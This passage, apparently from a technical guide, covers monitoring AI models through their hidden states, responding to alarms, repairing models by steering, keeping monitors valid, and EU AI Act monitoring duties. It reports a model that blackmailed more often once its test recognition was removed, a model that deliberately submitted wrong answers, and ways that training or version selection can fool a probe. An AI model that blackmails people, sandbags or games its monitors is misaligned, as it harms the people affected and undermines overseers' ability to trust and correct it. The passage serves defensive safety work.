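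Test recognition also seems to affect behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports on a blackmail test in which researchers removed 28 directions linked to recognising evaluations. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180 runs. Removing so many directions may have had other effects, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the original zero shows how the model would behave outside a test.

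### Written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is an output, but it also affects what the model writes next, because the model takes each word back in as input. The reasoning can therefore reveal a plan before the model acts on it. It can also leave out the cause of an action or contradict the action. The Decoder describes a model that listed ten correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of those to wrong answers.

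Removing mentions of testing from a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour that accompanied them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. After they resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained, it still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller experiment with another model, the gap was 65 points.

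The Decoder concludes that written reasoning is losing much of its value for safety. The blackmail test is a reason for more caution, because the written reasoning there showed recognition the NLA missed. A team that can get both written reasoning and NLA readings should keep both, and shouldn't treat the absence of a sign in either as proof that nothing is there.

### What each kind of check can answer

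A model harms people through its outputs and actions, which a customer or regulator can check without access to the weights. The result doesn't depend on the choice of layer, dictionary or probe. It is also often unclear whether internal readings add anything to a careful reading of the transcript.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools for reading a model's internals help predict its behaviour. The researchers collected odd behaviour by two models and edited the prompts to find its causes. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a model trained to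 answer questions about hidden states than with the transcript alone.

The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. NLA text included a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Anyone with access to the model can find out by changing the prompt and rerunning the model.

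Internal readings are more informative than outputs when the same output could have more than one explanation. For example, an investigator can't tell from a refusal to blackmail whether the model would also refuse outside a test. In the experiment with the chocolate-loving model, automated investigators with NLAs but no access to the model's training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Investigators without NLAs found it in less than 3%.

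Denamganaï argues that internal access can help only with questions that the transcript doesn't settle. The number of such questions depends on who reads the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the period of a book or a writer's native language, and it usually did better when given NLA text about its own hidden states than when given the document. But Opus 4.8, given only the document, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. So before concluding that only internals could have revealed something, a team should have a stronger model read the transcript.

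| Question | Check that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the system produce something harmful? | The outputs and actions |
| Would a different request have changed the answer? | Running the model on that request |
| Does the model represent something that it hasn't stated? | Hidden states, confirmed by another method |
| Does that representation affect the answer? | Altering the hidden state and running the model again |
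| Has an update changed the model in ways the output tests missed? | Hidden states or weights, compared with the reference model |
| Did the fault arise after the last hidden state? | The model's token probabilities, compared with the text it sent |

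## Responding to an alarm and keeping the monitor valid

Suppose a developer updates a model that describes security-camera pictures, then reruns it on 10,000 saved test photographs. A feature named "knife" was active in 100 of them before the update and is now active in 300. That is above the alarm threshold of 200, so someone has to decide how to respond.

### From the alarm to a decision

The team should first check that the reading is real. A second run with the same weights and photographs should also give about 300. If it gives 100, something went wrong in the first run. The team should also rerun the reference model on the same machine. If the reference now gives 300 too, the cause is probably a change in how the software prepares the photographs, not the update. The team should save the weights, inputs and readings before attempting a repair, because a repair can destroy the evidence.

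The next step is to look at the 200 or so photographs that newly activate the feature, along with any that have stopped activating it. Someone who doesn't know the scores should label them, mixed in with photographs that don't activate the feature, because a person who expects knives will tend to see knives. Suppose 150 of the 200 show people holding phones.

That suggests a specific failure the team can test for. The team collects 300 new photographs of people holding phones and asks both versions what each person is holding. If the new version answers "a knife" 12 times and the old one never does, the update has introduced an error rate of about 4%, give or take 2 percentage points. If neither version makes the mistake, then by the rule of three, the rate is below about 1%. That bound applies only to that question, so the team should also try other wordings, such as "Is anyone in danger?"

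The team can then choose between several responses:

- Block individual answers. This suits a live detector with few false alarms.
- Restrict the service, for example by having a person confirm every report of a weapon.
- Roll back to the previous version. This is quick if the team has kept everything that version needs, but it also brings back any faults the update had fixed.
- Retrain, with different data or a different method. This takes longest, and the new version needs the same checks.
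- Accept the change, if the tests find no harm. The team should record its reasons and the new expected reading, or the same alarm will go off after every update.

This order assumes that waiting does little harm. If an agent may be breaking into other people's computers, the team should stop it first and investigate afterwards, as OpenAI did when it paused its long-running model in 2026. OpenAI's most urgent alerts usually arrive within 15 minutes, but even an alert that fast is of little use if the person who receives it has no authority to stop the agent.

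### What repairs have achieved

Rolling back doesn't help if the reference model already had the fault, and a company may not want to lose the update's other changes. Researchers have tried several ways to repair a multimodal model instead.

Gulati and Raval tried to repair the Gemma3-4B model they had fine-tuned on racist commentary. They assumed the repair team wouldn't know what the harmful data was about, so they trained the model on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject. The misalignment score fell from 70.71 to 40.79. The steering described earlier, which subtracts the average change in hidden states, lowered the score only to about 50.

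The original model scored 1.37, so restoring it would have worked far better than either repair. Anyone who can calculate the steering vector must also have the original model. Steering therefore makes most sense as a temporary measure, or when the update taught the model something worth keeping. The experiment doesn't show how much of a useful skill would survive steering, because the harmful training wasn't meant to teach one.

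The steering strength also has to be chosen carefully. Subtracting 1.1 times the vector gave a score of about 55 at both layers Gulati and Raval tried. At 1.7 times, the score fell further at layer 20 but rose to 69.09 at layer 25, probably because the answers there had become less coherent.

Khayatan and colleagues applied steering to gender bias, safety, and ordinary answers. They computed the steering vector as the difference between the averages of two sets of examples. About 50 examples were enough for a clear effect, and using more than 500 added little. Steering therefore takes far fewer resources than retraining.

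Their results on ordinary questions show the kind of side effects a safety team should look for. They tried to make LLaVA answer "black" instead of "white" on a sample of 5,000 questions. "White" answers fell by 98, but "black" answers rose by 441, so at least 343 of the new "black" answers must have replaced answers other than "white". Accuracy on open questions, which include questions about colours, fell from 71% to 58%. Steering Qwen2-VL from "yes" to "no" did more damage: the model gave a yes-or-no answer to about 1,170 more questions than before, and its accuracy on open questions fell from 75% to 41%. The same change lowered LLaVA's accuracy on open questions by only 2 points, so a team can't assume that a setting that is safe on one model is safe on another.

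Batra and colleagues removed the single top unsafe feature from PaliGemma 2 for each of six categories, including self-harm, privacy and violence. On VLSBench, a set of requests whose harmful intent is clear only from the image, attack success fell by 18 to 28 percentage points, with an average of 24. Accuracy on general visual questions changed by less than 1 point.

Those six features were the best of 1,061 candidates. On average, removing a candidate feature lowered attack success by 9.7 points. Some removals made the model produce broken text instead of a refusal. Batra and colleagues had to filter these out afterwards, because otherwise a model that could no longer write properly would have looked safer. They also checked that removal didn't make the model respond unsafely to harmless requests, but with only 100 examples, even zero unsafe responses would be consistent with a true rate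 of up to 3%. Their tests don't show whether the model can still recognise violence for a legitimate purpose, such as sorting reported images for a moderator.

Sometimes an alarm concerns a lost ability rather than a new harm. To address this kind of problem, Batra and colleagues combined steering at several layers with the direction of a relevant feature. On the pretrained version of PaliGemma 2, this raised accuracy on spatial questions by 12.6 points, compared with 9.0 for steering at one layer. For reading text in images, the combined method raised accuracy by 4.0 points, compared with 2.2 for steering at one layer. The method requires a reference model that already has the ability, which is another reason to keep old versions.

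### When a repair changes only the reading

A monitor may be unable to judge a repair that uses the monitor's own direction. If a team removes a feature with direction v from a hidden state y, as in the removal tests described earlier, a probe that reads the same direction at that point gives

(y − (y · v)v) · v = y · v − y · v = 0

The reading is zero whether or not the model still behaves badly.

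Steering has a similar problem. If the team subtracts the average change from every hidden state at a layer, their average returns to its original value, so a monitor of average drift at that layer would show no drift on those prompts. If the team subtracts 1.1 times the average change, the monitor would show a small drift in the opposite direction, yet Gulati and Raval's model still scored 55 for misalignment at that strength. After a repair, the team therefore has to test the model's answers, and should take any internal readings with a method that the repair didn't use.

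Training a model against its monitor can spoil the readings in the same way. Suppose a developer adds the probe's score to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + μ × probe score

Training then rewards any change that lowers the score, whether the model stops the harmful behaviour or its hidden states move away from the direction that the probe reads. For example, the street photograph's "bus" score can fall from 3.6 to zero while the third number in its hidden state stays at 7. If the behaviour depends on that third number, the behaviour hasn't changed. Tiwari and colleagues' text-only results suggest that this is a real possibility, because the features that moved their truth probe most had relatively little effect on the model's answers.

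Choosing between versions can have the same effect without any change to the loss. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful versions, independently each time, and a team keeps retraining on bad data until a version passes. The chance that a harmful version passes within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. It seems wise to keep at least one monitor out of both training and selection, and to use it only on the final candidate.

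### How a monitor goes out of date

A monitor can also become unreliable when nobody has trained against it. In the earlier example, the average bus photograph scored 5.8 and the average photograph of another vehicle scored 0.8, so a sensible threshold was the midpoint, 3.3. Suppose an update moves every hidden state by (−1.5, −2, 0). All scores fall by 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.5, so the average bus photograph now scores 3.3, the same as the threshold, and the monitor will miss about half of the buses. It still ranks photographs as well as before, so lowering the threshold by 2.5, to 0.8, fixes the problem.

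If the update instead rotates the "bus" direction, so that buses differ from other vehicles only in the third number, the old probe gives buses and other vehicles the same average score. Changing the threshold can't fix that, so the team has to fit a new probe.

| What changes | What can happen to the monitor | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Scores shift, or directions turn | Test on labelled cases; reset the threshold or refit |
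| Training method or length | Drift builds up at a different speed | Calibration runs with the new method |
| Number or size of layers | Old directions may not fit the new model | Choice of layer, directions and calibration |
| Image encoder, connector or resizing code | Image readings change while text readings stay normal | Directions and thresholds for images |
| Inputs | Error rates change although the model hasn't | Label recent cases and reset the threshold |

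Nghiem and colleagues measured some of these effects with their seven-trait monitor in text-only models. Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints when applied to full fine-tuning of the same models. The AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, so the readings ranked checkpoints well, but the threshold no longer fitted. Drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within 10 steps with full fine-tuning.

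Moving to another model caused much larger errors. A random forest calibrated on the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Refitting it on that model's own calibration runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. The original calibration worked well on Phi-4, which is a similar size, so size alone doesn't show whether a monitor will transfer.

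Refitting did not restore comparable performance when the model was misaligned before the new training began, presumably because the monitor measures change from the starting point and a model that starts out misaligned has less room to change. Gulati and Raval's model was imperfectly repaired and still scored 41 after its safe training. A team that adopted it as the new reference could hide the remaining problem from its own monitor, so the reference should remain the last version that passed a full set of tests.

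### A maintenance routine

Each saved reference should include the model and the monitor's layer numbers, directions, dictionary, thresholds and labelled cases. Every reading should include the reference's version number, so that nobody compares scores from different probes.

The bundle should also name the judge model that graded the calibration answers, because its provider may withdraw it. Nghiem and colleagues graded their 36 test runs with GPT-4o and then again with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two judges agreed on which runs were dangerous, though not always on individual answers. A team that has to change judges can run a similar check on a sample the old judge has already graded.

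The routine also includes testing the monitor on models with a known fault. With Gulati and Raval's face data, a team can train one version on the safe answers and another on the harmful ones, then check that the monitor flags only the second. Gulati and Raval also trained on data that was 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% harmful. A similar series would show how small a fault the monitor can detect. The test set should include a version that misbehaves only on images, like Gulati and Raval's rank-8 model. The team must make sure that none of these models reaches users.

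Passing such a test is limited evidence that a monitor works. If a monitor catches all of 20 faulty models, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because a monitor with that miss rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Those models also cover only the faults that someone thought to plant. Nghiem and colleagues did not test deliberately hidden triggers or models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

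The monitor also needs freshly labelled cases from live use. With 50 bad cases and 1,000 harmless ones a month, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for a detection rate of 90% and about 0.3 points for a false-positive rate of 1%. The team would probably notice a fall in detection to 70%, but not to 85%. Some of the bad cases have to come from random samples and users' complaints, as well as from the monitor's own alarms. Images and text need separate counts too.

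When a check shows that the monitor has become worse, the team can reset the threshold or refit the monitor. It should reserve some labelled cases for testing only. Running the old and new monitors side by side for a few weeks also helps, because the requests on which they disagree show what the refit changed.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. The main rule is *Article 72*, whose current text is on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website. Providers must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the risks, and have a written monitoring plan. They must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements.

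Whether a large multimodal model is high-risk under the Act depends on how it is used. Annex III lists sensitive areas such as biometrics, education, employment and border control, while Annex I covers AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A model may therefore fall under Article 72 when it helps to diagnose patients, but it does not when it captions holiday photographs.

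The start date for Article 72 is open to interpretation. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), by the privacy think tank FPF, notes that this summer's amendment left it unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has been in force since 27 July. It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and contain most of the duties for them, including those of the organisations that use them. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The amendment doesn't postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 72.

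Formally, therefore, Article 72 already applies. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a policy tracker entry, takes this view for products under Section A of Annex I. But the duty seems to have little practical effect as of December 2026, because providers would be monitoring compliance with requirements that don't apply yet. The amended Article 111 supports this reading. For systems already on the market when the postponed sections take effect, the Act will generally apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

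The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. Providers will need both because, as Gauci (2026) points out in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, the Act requires monitoring, but NIST found that monitoring has no agreed metrics or validated methods.

The rules differ for robots because the amendment moves machinery to Section B of Annex I, where Article 72 doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent monitoring duties into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

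Article 73 of the EU AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate reporting duties under Article 55, as Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains. The Article 55 duties have not been postponed, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* says enforcement of the obligations for general-purpose models formally began on that date.

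Article 72 requires data on performance, which a provider can gather from outputs, logs and complaints, so it doesn't require access to a model's internals. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model may gain some access through Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The company and its supplier must agree in writing on the "technical access" needed to comply with the Act. This could presumably include hidden states, but the text doesn't mention them, and Article 25 is among the postponed provisions.

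The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, supervises many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can order companies under its supervision to give it access to their AI systems and explain them, though here too the text doesn't specify access to weights or hidden states. It can also order them to keep the data and documents needed to assess compliance, which could include old monitoring records.
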